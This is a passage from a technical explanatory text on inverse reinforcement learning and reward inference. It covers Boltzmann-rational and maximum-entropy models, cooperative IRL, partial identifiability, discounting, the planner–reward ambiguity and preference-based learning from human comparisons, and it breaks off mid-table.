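The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. In the machine example, repairing the worn machine has a Q⋆ of 18 and running it has a Q⋆ of 17.2. At β = 0 the owner chooses at random. At β = 1 the probability that the owner repairs the machine is 69 per cent, and at β = 5 it is 98 per cent. As β grows without limit, the owner becomes perfectly rational.

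This model lets the learner compare reward functions by how well they predict the behaviour. Suppose the person chooses room 2 in nine of ten choices. The best fit has β × 0.9 × (R(2) − R(1)) = ln 9, or about 2.2. A zero reward makes both rooms equally likely, so the observed sequence of choices is about 40 times less probable than under the best fit. The zero reward therefore no longer explains the behaviour perfectly, even without an added criterion about gaps or simplicity. However, the data fix only the product of β and the difference in reward, so a careful person with a mild preference can behave the same way as a careless person with a strong one.

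Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir used this model in 2007 to put inverse reinforcement learning in Bayesian form. The learner starts with a prior probability for each reward function and updates these probabilities with every observed action. *Inverse Reward Design* used a similar formula for the rewards that designers write, and preference-based methods use one for comparisons.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached an exponential model by another route. Many probability distributions over trajectories have the same average feature totals as the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which means the most spread out, so that the model favours no trajectory without evidence. If transitions are deterministic, this distribution is

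P(τ) ∝ exp(w · φ(τ))

where φ(τ) is the feature total of the trajectory τ. Two routes with the same total reward are equally likely, and a route whose reward is one unit lower is about 2.7 times less likely. To fit the weights, the algorithm raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the demonstrations than the model predicts, and lowers the weight of any that is less common. It stops when the two agree. Like Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, it matches feature totals, but it also yields a probability for every trajectory, which is useful for noisy data. The researchers fitted the weights to over 100,000 miles of GPS records from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and used the result to recommend routes.

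When transitions are random, applying the formula directly would also make lucky outcomes exponentially more likely, as if someone who buys a lottery ticket could choose to win. The maximum causal entropy version avoids this by letting each choice depend only on what has happened so far. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) described this version as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

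All these models treat mistakes as noise around the best choice. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that people also err systematically, for example by misjudging very high and very low probabilities. If someone buys lottery tickets because they overestimate the chance of winning, a Boltzmann model may infer that they enjoy gambling. The model also implies that adding a third option never changes the relative odds of the first two. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between a train and a bus, and the bus company paints half its buses a new colour. If the model counts the colours as separate options, the train's predicted share falls from a half to a third.

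### Explaining, imitating and acting on someone's behalf

How much these errors matter depends on what the inferred reward is for. One use is to explain or predict behaviour. The survey lists work on predicting taxi routes and pedestrian movements, as well as a project in which the learner inferred the preferences of patrolling guards in order to slip past them. The learner needed an accurate model of the guards' goals, though it was not trying to help achieve them. For this purpose, a reward function is good if it predicts well.

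Inverse reinforcement learning is also used for imitation, where the learner succeeds if it performs as well as the demonstrator. In an early success, researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and trained a remote-controlled helicopter on the resulting reward to perform advanced manoeuvres. Researchers can use an inferred reward for imitation without endorsing it. For example, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm successfully imitated a "nasty" driver who sought collisions with other cars.

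The inferred reward becomes a normative target, a standard for what ought to happen, only when an agent uses it to act on the person's behalf. Suppose someone presses the snooze button every weekday morning. A reward function that gives a high value to ten more minutes in bed predicts this well, and a simulated person who maximises it will behave similarly. A household robot that maximises the same function for the sleeper will switch the alarm off. Whether that helps depends on what the sleeper really wants, which we can't determine just from how well the function predicts snoozing.

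The three uses also need different tests. For prediction, one can count how often the inferred reward leads to the demonstrated action. According to the survey, this count can mislead when the aim is to complete a task, because a single wrong action in a crucial state may make the whole task fail. The survey recommends comparing the values of the learned policy and the demonstrator's policy under the true reward. Researchers can do this in experiments where they have written the true reward themselves, but no such function is available for an agent that serves a real person.

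### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the clearest formal statement of the third use. It identifies two faults in the simple plan of observing a person, inferring the reward and maximising it. The first is that the robot adopts the person's reward as its own. If it learns from someone's morning behaviour that coffee is rewarding, it will try to get coffee for itself, when it should aim to bring about what is rewarding for the person. The second is that the plan assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would show the robot where the spare coffee is kept, and the robot would ask questions.

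"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models reward inference as a game between a human and a robot. At the start, chance selects a parameter θ, which determines the reward function. Only the human observes θ. At each step, both see the state, act, and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the human's action and a_R the robot's. Because they share this reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it to the robot.

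An example in the paper shows why optimal demonstrations can teach a robot poorly. A human wants paperclips and staples, and values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The human first makes two items of any kind while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more.

| Human makes | Human's items are worth | Robot then makes | Robot's items are worth | Total |
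|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Someone who maximises reward in isolation makes two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour learns only that θ is below one half, and produces 90 staples. By making one of each item instead, the human gives up 0.02 in reward but shows the robot that the two are almost equally valuable. In the best joint solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55).

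Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ (the probability it gives to each possible value), so the robot doesn't need to remember the whole interaction. When the robot acts alone, it does best on average by maximising the reward for the mean θ of its belief. The same averaging would send a robot across the lava in *Inverse Reward Design*, so the result depends on the prior including the right possibilities and on average reward being the right objective.

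One experiment compared learning from an expert with learning from a teacher, using a simulated grid and 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot used maximum-entropy inference. The simulated expert walked straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The simulated teacher gave up some reward to visit other valuable places as well. With either 3 or 10 features, the robot inferred a more accurate reward function from the teacher and performed significantly better when it then acted on its own. It learned best when it expected the human to be moderately reliable. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, it couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions that led to the same path. Since no people took part, the experiment shows that teaching helps under the model's assumptions,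 but not how people really teach.

Solving such games exactly takes a lot of computation. In the original method, the number of options to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. Their method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational. In the larger problems it could solve, the simulated human again taught the robot, and the robot did better by interpreting the human's actions as teaching.

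### Should an agent pursue the preferences it infers?

In the cooperative game, the robot is uncertain about θ, but θ is fixed and the human knows it from the start. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that people generally have anything like θ for a robot to discover. They regard preferences as products of values and reasons, which people often work out only when they face a choice. A preference alone doesn't include the reason behind it. Someone who prefers the train to the plane may be afraid of flying or concerned about the climate, and only the climate concern is also a reason to cycle to work rather than drive.

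Some choices also leave people without a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. This person may find neither option better, but not find them equally good either. A scalar reward cannot represent this lack of preference, so a robot in the cooperative game has to treat it as uncertainty about θ and will eventually favour one country.

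Even a settled preference may be a poor guide to what an agent ought to do. Expected-utility theory requires preferences to be consistent, but it doesn't distinguish good preferences from bad ones. People adapt their preferences to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and an angry person may want to hurt someone. Preferences also change, and an agent that optimises current preferences may manipulate later ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role. For a general assistant, this would mean respecting the user's values, leaving hard choices to the user, and refusing to harm others.

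Defenders of preferences can answer part of this by appealing to informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. A learner that models how people reason with limited time can give more weight to decisions made after longer thought. In the alarm example, setting the alarm the evening before would count for more than pressing snooze while half asleep. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It works when people correct a mistake, but some changes, such as taking up a new way of life, replace one set of values with another. The later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones, so the agent can't choose between them on that basis.

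The objection is also weaker for limited tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that people buying groceries or planning a trip are usually willing to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort. A reward function can represent such a trade-off, and if the system that maximises it has a narrow scope, a mistake does limited damage. But they doubt that one can build a general assistant by giving it a separate reward for each context. If the assistant adds up rewards across contexts, it has an incentive to steer the user towards requests that are easy to satisfy.

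Inference from people is still necessary even if preferences are rejected as the target. When companies train language models on human judgements, the judges usually assess whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they would personally like to receive it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this as evidence that current practice already aims at standards and uses preferences as data about them. Under this reading, the mathematics of reward inference can stay much the same, but the inferred reward represents those standards rather than the judges' personal preferences.

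Their proposal leaves open who should set the standards. An assistant that departs from a user's preferences in the name of good assistance may impose someone else's idea of a good life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards, and want the assistant to respect the user's autonomy. The robot might respect the autonomy of the person with the alarm by asking in the evening what it should do in the morning. It would still need a rule for what to do if the person tells it in the morning to forget what they agreed.

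## What behaviour leaves undetermined about rewards and discounts

A reward function can fit a person's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong, as with the person who always goes to room 2. Researchers call this problem partial identifiability, which means that several reward functions fit even unlimited data equally well.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for when this ambiguity matters. Let f(R) be the behaviour that a reward function R produces, and let g(R) be whatever the learner wants to compute from R, such as a plan for a robot. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data on that behaviour can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The ambiguity is harmless if g(R₁) = g(R₂) for every such pair. A wrong reward function may therefore be good enough for repeating a task in the same environment, but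 not for planning in a new environment or with a new discount.

### Potential-based shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change a reward function that never changes which policies are optimal. It uses a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, with 0 for any state that ends the task. The new reward for going from s to s′ is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

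For example, a walker in a valley can climb straight to a summit for a reward of 5, or go to a hut for a reward of 0 and then climb to the summit for a reward of 6. The walk ends at the summit. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potentials be 2 for the valley, 10 for the hut and 0 for the summit.

| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| valley to summit | 5 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |
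| valley to hut | 0 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 7 |
| hut to summit | 6 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −4 |

Under the original reward, the direct route has a return of 5 and the hut route has a return of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Under the new reward, the direct route has a return of 3 and the hut route has a return of 7 − 0.9 × 4 = 3.4. Both returns have fallen by 2, the potential of the valley, so the hut route is still better by 0.4.

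The same thing happens on any trajectory, because the potential of each later state enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount, the potential of the starting state, so designers can use it without changing which policies are optimal. If the bonus for touching the ball in the soccer example had this form, the agent would lose the bonus when it left the ball, and could not increase its return by touching the ball repeatedly.

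The same fact is a problem for someone who infers rewards from behaviour. A walker with the original reward enjoys the climb from the hut, while a walker with the new one loves arriving at huts and dislikes that climb. Both take the same route, so the route doesn't show which reward a walker has.

The cancellation works only if the shaping term uses the agent's γ. At γ = 0.8, the original reward favours the direct route by 5 to 4.8, but the new reward, built for γ = 0.9, favours the hut by 3.8 (7 − 0.8 × 4) to 3. Two reward functions that are equivalent for a person with one discount can therefore specify different tasks for a robot with another.

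### Optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which rewards remain possible when the learner knows the environment and the discount γ. If the demonstrator is optimal and shows every optimal action, the learner can assign any value Ψ(s) to each state s. A reward function then fits if the expected reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s) for every optimal action and is less than Ψ(s), by any amount, for every other action. This extends Ng and Russell's condition to rewards that depend on the action and the next state.

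A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals more. If the learner knows β and has unlimited data, it can infer the difference in Q⋆ between two actions in the same state from how often the demonstrator chooses each. Skalse and colleagues prove that the reward can then vary only by potential-based shaping and by moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing the average. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 2 and 2.

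None of this affects the optimal policy in the demonstrator's own environment, but it can in another. In the example of the van and the bridge, an attempt to cross never leaves the van at the barrier while the bridge is open, so the reward for that event has no effect on behaviour and a learner could set it at 100. After the bridge closes, the van would keep trying to cross because it would earn 100 for every failed attempt. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the transition probabilities for a state and action change, a reward function can fit the old behaviour and give that action any expected reward in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that may depend on the next state. A learner can rule out this problem by assuming that rewards don't depend on the next state, but the ambiguity from shaping remains.

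### Several environments or several discounts

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count what is missing. Their demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model, which gives every action some probability. On a grid with 10,000 cells and four moves, a reward for each state and action consists of 40,000 numbers. The four probabilities in each cell add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 30,000 independent numbers. The missing 10,000 are the values of the states. Cao and colleagues prove that, for any choice of values v, exactly one reward function produces both the observed policy and those values:

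R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here λ sets how much the demonstrator randomises. The terms in v are potential-based shaping with Φ = −v. The learner can infer how attractive each action is overall, but not how much of that comes from immediate reward and how much from the future.

A second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount or environment can distinguish the original reward from the shaped one. Another walker with the original reward and γ = 0.8 tends to take the direct route, which the shaped reward doesn't predict. On the grid, comparing two demonstrators gives 40,000 equations for 20,000 unknown values. If the actions have sufficiently varied effects, these equations fix the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also gives an exact condition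 for when two demonstrators who differ only in their discounts are enough.

These theorems require demonstrators who have exactly the same reward function and whose discounts the learner already knows. That is easy to arrange in a simulation, but with two real people, a learner would have trouble telling a difference in patience from a difference in taste. Cao and colleagues also warn that the equations can be badly conditioned, so small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

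Observing one person in several environments avoids the need to assume that different people have identical tastes. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study a learner that can place the demonstrator in any environment. The number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments guarantee that the learned reward transfers to new environments, even if they don't fully identify the reward.

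If only one environment is available, the analyst can choose among the possible reward functions by convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) imposes a normalisation, for instance by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, and then recovers a single reward function with standard statistical tools. The result is correct if the normalisation is true, for example if doing nothing is worth zero in every state. Otherwise, the method returns one of the many reward functions that fit the behaviour, and the analyst's normalisation determines which one.

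### The assumed discount

Suppose a person chooses a reward of x after one step over a reward of y after four. With a fixed discount γ, this choice means γx > γ⁴y, or y < x / γ³. The inferred bound is y < 1.37x if the learner uses γ = 0.9, and y < 1.03x if it uses γ = 0.99.

Suppose x is worth 100 to the person, y is worth 120, and the person's γ is 0.9. Taking x is then the right choice, because 0.9 × 100 = 90 and 0.9⁴ × 120 is about 79. The learner that assumes γ is 0.99 attributes this choice to a low value of y instead of to impatience, so it excludes every value of y above about 103, including the true one. If its estimate of y is below 100, a robot that uses the estimate and can deliver either item immediately will deliver x, although the person values y more.

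### Choosing the discount from data

Many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms take the discount factor γ as known, as *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) points out. Without restrictions on the reward, γ can't be learned from the same data, because behaviour in one environment is compatible with every discount. For each γ between 0 and 1, Xu and colleagues describe the set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. This set is never empty, since it always includes the reward for copying the policy.

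Xu and colleagues learn the discount for a different purpose, to imitate an expert better from few demonstrations. They use 80 per cent of the demonstrations for training and 20 per cent for validation. They fit a reward function to the training data for each of 20 values of γ, and keep the γ whose policy makes the fewest wrong choices on the validation data.

They tested this on four kinds of simulated grid, with ten random environments of each kind. The experts were optimal at γ = 0.99. In every task, and with every amount of data, the most expert-like policy came from a γ below 0.99. The best γ was high when data were very scarce, fell as data increased, and then rose again. The method did nearly as well as choosing γ using the expert's entire policy, and clearly better than using the true value of 0.99.

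The γ that imitates best is therefore not an estimate of the expert's γ. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. A higher γ allows more policies to be optimal for some reward, and with few demonstrations the learner may pick one that matches the data by chance. The number of such policies grows with γ only if the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed. Otherwise, any policy can be made optimal at every γ by a reward for copying it.

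Their theorem bounds the loss from having little data and from planning with the wrong γ, but the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. With a true γ of 0.99 and a learned γ of 0.9, the term for the wrong γ alone allows a loss of 90 times the largest reward, when the best possible return is 100 times the largest reward. The experiments are better evidence, and they support choosing γ by validation for imitation. The γ chosen this way should not be taken as a measure of how patient a person is.

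### Demonstrators who discount hyperbolically

A single γ may not describe the person. Experiments in the behavioural sciences suggest that hyperbolic discounting fits people better. It gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive constant. With k = 1 the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Delaying an immediate reward by one step halves its weight, but delaying a reward from step 9 to step 10 reduces its weight by only about 9 per cent.

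Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show the consequences with a gym. A person can buy a membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for 0. After buying, the person can exercise, for −16, and then enjoy the benefits, for 30, or go home, again for 0. With k = 1, the plan to buy and exercise looks like this at the two moments of choice:

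| Moment | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before buying | −1 | −16 / 2 = −8 | 30 / 3 = 10 | 1 |
| After buying | already paid | −16 | 30 / 2 = 15 | −1 |

At the start, the plan is worth 1 more than going home. Once the person has the membership, going home is worth 1 more than exercising, even though nothing about the gym has changed and the person has learned nothing new.

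A fixed γ rules out such reversals. Each step that passes multiplies the weight of every remaining reward by the same factor, 1/γ, so the ranking of the remaining options does not change. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that, among discounts that depend only on elapsed time, only the exponential γᵗ is consistent over time. The choice between a reward at step t and another at step t + 1 depends on the ratio of their weights. If the choice must never change as the rewards come nearer, this ratio must be the same at every t, which makes the weights exponential. The result does not cover discounts that vary with the state and action.

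When preferences change over time, "best policy" can mean more than one thing. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of demonstrator, all of which would be optimal under a fixed γ.

- A *resolute* person sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, and so buys the membership and exercises.
- A *naïve* person always takes the first step of the plan that looks best now, without expecting to abandon it, and so buys the membership and goes home.
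- A *sophisticated* person foresees the change of mind. This person knows that buying would lead to going home, for a total of −1, and goes home straight away.

A learner that assumes a fixed γ would misread the naïve person. If going home is worth 0, buying a membership and then not using it is optimal only if the purchase itself is worth at least 0. The learner would infer that the person likes, or at least doesn't mind, buying memberships.

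Using the correct behavioural model removes this error but not the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate give each of the three demonstrators a Boltzmann version that makes mistakes. They prove that, for the naïve and sophisticated versions, rewards that differ by a form of potential-based shaping can still produce the same behaviour. In the gym example, the following two reward functions both assign 0 to going home and produce the same naïve behaviour.

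| Reward function | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Likes memberships | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Under both reward functions, buying the membership initially looks 1 better than going home, and exercising later looks 1 worse than going home. The Boltzmann model therefore predicts the same choice frequencies for both, including mistakes. An agent that plans with γ = 0.9 should exercise under the first reward function, for a return of 8.9. Under the second, it should buy the membership and go home, for a return of 1, because exercising would reduce the return to 0.1. Even with the person's own hyperbolic weights, the best initial plan includes exercise only under the first reward function. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the person bought the membership intending to use it.

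The problem extends beyond the gym example. Skalse and Abate consider any environment that always ends after a limited number of steps and in which some choice affects where the person goes next. They prove that every reward function in such an environment has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under γ, unless γ equals the weight of the next step relative to the current one, which is 1/2 for the gym-goer. Even then, some environments cause the same problem unless the two discounts agree over the whole horizon. The theorem also covers a person who discounts at 0.9 and a robot that plans at 0.99, so the problem can arise without hyperbolic discounting.

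The theorem means that the behaviour gives a learner no grounds for preferring the right counterpart to the wrong one, though the learner may have other grounds. Skalse and Abate also leave open which of their three models describes people best. A robot serving the gym-goer would still have to choose between the person's wishes when buying the membership and their wishes when going home.

### Goals and planning errors

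The gym-goer could be someone who wants to be fit and plans badly, or someone who likes memberships and plans well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can never tell from behaviour alone which of these descriptions is right. They define a planner as the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of a person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner p and a reward function R together explain a policy π if p(R) = π.

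If the planner may be anything, every reward function explains every policy. One only has to choose a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Armstrong and Mindermann list several other explanations that fit any person perfectly:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| does what this person does, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| maximises immediate reward | 1 for acting as this person does, otherwise 0 |
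| minimises immediate reward | −1 for acting as this person does, otherwise 0 |
| the person's true planner, applied to the reward with its sign reversed | the person's true reward with its sign reversed |

In the last row the two reversals cancel, so someone who wants to be healthy and pursues health competently behaves exactly like someone who wants to be ill but is systematically wrong about how to become ill.

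Observing behaviour in more environments doesn't solve this problem, because an unknown planner may do anything in a new environment. More environments helped Cao and colleagues because the form of the planner was known. The possible harm is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an agent does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall under some reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

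When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward generates the policy, so no pair that explains the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. The first three pairs in the table are close to this minimum because they consist of the policy plus a few lines of code. The sign-reversed pair is about as long as the true one, since it only adds two minus signs. These comparisons assume a programming language that can express such operations briefly.

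They argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than these. It has to record, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers sway what someone will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Cultures and individuals disagree about what counts as a mistake, so a reasonable pair also contains choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. Despite long efforts, nobody has found a simple procedure for deriving goals from behaviour.

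Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. Human behaviour is also complex, so the complexity of the reasonable pair proves little by itself. If brains work by something like planning towards goals, that pair might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The same reasoning would also count against the laws of physics, since one can always replace them with a list of everything that happens.

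This objection does not rule out the sign-reversed pair. However short the true pair is, its reversal is only slightly longer, so simplicity favours the true pair slightly at best. Both pairs predict the same behaviour, but a robot that is supposed to help would pursue opposite goals depending on which one it used.

Ruling out such explanations therefore requires assumptions beyond behaviour and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare the situation to David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. They hope that minimal assumptions about planners and rewards will make it possible to infer the rest from enough data. People regularly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

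If we make the modest assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, we can exclude the reversed pair and the zero reward. We can't yet exclude the reward for acting as this person does, under which the person is perfectly rational. To exclude that one, we can also assume that goals stay the same when circumstances change. Under this assumption, a driver who turns round at a closed bridge and takes the ring road was not simply being rewarded for following the old route.

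How well this works in practice is less clear. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a model of the planner from behaviour. They assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so they started by training the model on simulated optimal demonstrations. Assuming perfect optimality failed when the demonstrator made random errors, and assuming Boltzmann errors failed when there were none, which supports learning the planner. But for some demonstrators with a bias and no random errors, assuming optimality worked better than learning. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because where such a demonstrator ends up still reveals the goal.

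An assumption about the demonstrator can also be too weak to identify the reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is still learning, and assumes only that their average loss from mistakes eventually approaches zero. In general, this reveals which action the person prefers in each state, but not how the other actions compare. Adding the Boltzmann model restores guarantees about the reward, but an exactly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the value of every action, which someone who is still learning doesn't.

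Stronger assumptions may be false. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In the paper's experiments across several biases and environments, however, the reward error shrank as the model came closer to the person's real behaviour.

A known bias can even help an observer infer rewards. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of the rewards beyond it, so their behaviour reveals nothing about those rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer where it is.

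The learner could also ask the gym-goer whether going home was a mistake. The answer would add a judgement that the behaviour alone doesn't contain, but Armstrong and Mindermann caution against treating such answers as final, because what people report about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

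## How preference-based reinforcement learning infers a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning also asks people questions, nearly always which of two pieces of behaviour is better. The person doesn't have to perform the task, so the method can teach behaviour that people recognise but can't demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip. To infer a reward function from the answers, the learner still needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people compare the two pieces.

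### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method its standard form. Three processes run side by side:

1. An agent acts in its environment and trains, with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, to maximise the reward r̂ that a neural network predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of segments from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person as video clips, each one or two seconds long. The person prefers one clip, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them.
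3. The system adjusts r̂ to fit all the answers so far, leaving out the pairs that the person declined to compare.

The third process needs a formula that turns rewards into predicted answers. Let Σr̂(σ) be the partial return of a segment σ, the sum of the predicted rewards within it. The predicted probability that the person prefers σ₁ to σ₂ is

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp(Σr̂(σ₁)) / [exp(Σr̂(σ₁)) + exp(Σr̂(σ₂))]

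This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It has the same form as the Boltzmann-rational model, with two segments in place of the available actions. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the segments' partial returns. If the returns are equal, each segment has a 50 per cent probability of being preferred. A difference of 1 raises the probability for the segment with the higher return to 73 per cent, a difference of 2 raises it to 88 per cent, and a difference of 4 raises it to 98 per cent. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

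The system then chooses r̂ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

loss(r̂) = −Σ [μ₁ log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁)]

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person preferred the first segment, and both are 1/2 if the person called them equal. A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the model gave the preferred segment a probability of 88 per cent, and 2.1 if it gave that segment only 12 per cent.

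In modeling how people answer, Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is much better, and the plain formula gives such mistakes almost no probability. They also don't discount rewards within a clip, which amounts to assuming that the person doesn't care when in the clip something happens. The comparisons therefore contain no information about γ, so the designer chooses the discount used to train the agent.

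In eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained on 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed in seven Atari video games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. The agent learned a good deal in most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert. Contractors needed three to five seconds per pair, so each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The backflip, for which no reward function existed, took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. The method thus required a practical amount of human time, though each robotics task and each game had only a single run with human answers.

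When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the agent found behaviour that the early clips hadn't covered. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the game's own score. The raters favoured any progress towards passing another car, even if the clip ended before the agent passed it. This helped the agent learn, but it also suggests that people judged a clip partly by what they expected to happen after it, which the partial return leaves out.

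### What people compare

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists states, actions and trajectories as things a person can compare. In chess, a person could say which of two positions is better, which of two moves is better in the same position, or which of two complete games a player should imitate. Wirth and colleagues treat state and action comparisons as special cases of trajectory comparisons. A person can also compare whole policies, as the designer Alice does in Abel and colleagues' account of tasks.

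Comparing short segments is a practical compromise between comparing whole trajectories and comparing single frames. A preference between two long trajectories doesn't show which of their many steps made the difference. Comparing single frames is inefficient because a person needs time just to understand the situation. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame. They collected about 100 times as many comparisons as earlier work on whole trajectories, using less than ten times as much human time.

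Pitis raises a more basic objection, that trajectories show what happened but not what was risked. Suppose one recording shows a driver who overtakes on a blind bend, meets nobody and arrives a minute early, and another shows a driver who waits behind a tractor. A rater who judges outcomes prefers the first recording, while one who judges decisions prefers the second. To judge the decision, the rater also has to guess what the first driver would have done if a lorry had appeared. The comparison therefore depends on an assumption that the rater may not notice making.

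A preference between two policies depends on where the driver starts, since one may be better in town and the other on the motorway. Pitis therefore applies his axioms to prospects, which combine a starting state with a policy, rather than to policies alone. A prospect includes the lorry, its probability and the driver's response to it.

Pitis acknowledges, however, that people can't easily state preferences over prospects. An agent only chooses between prospects that start from its current state, so nobody has to decide between driving carefully from one city and driving fast from another. A policy also covers every situation that might arise, and a short clip can't show them all. A preference model therefore has to connect the theory's preferences over prospects to data that compare segments.

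### Partial return and regret

Suppose a robot starts five steps from a goal and loses 1 point for every step until it gets there, with no discounting of future rewards. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the Bradley–Terry model on partial returns gives each a 50 per cent probability of being preferred, although most people would surely prefer the first.

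Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare segments by regret, which is how much value a segment loses compared with acting optimally from its first state. If transitions are deterministic,

regret(σ) = V⋆(first state) − [Σr(σ) + V⋆(last state)]

| Segment | Partial return | Steps still needed | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
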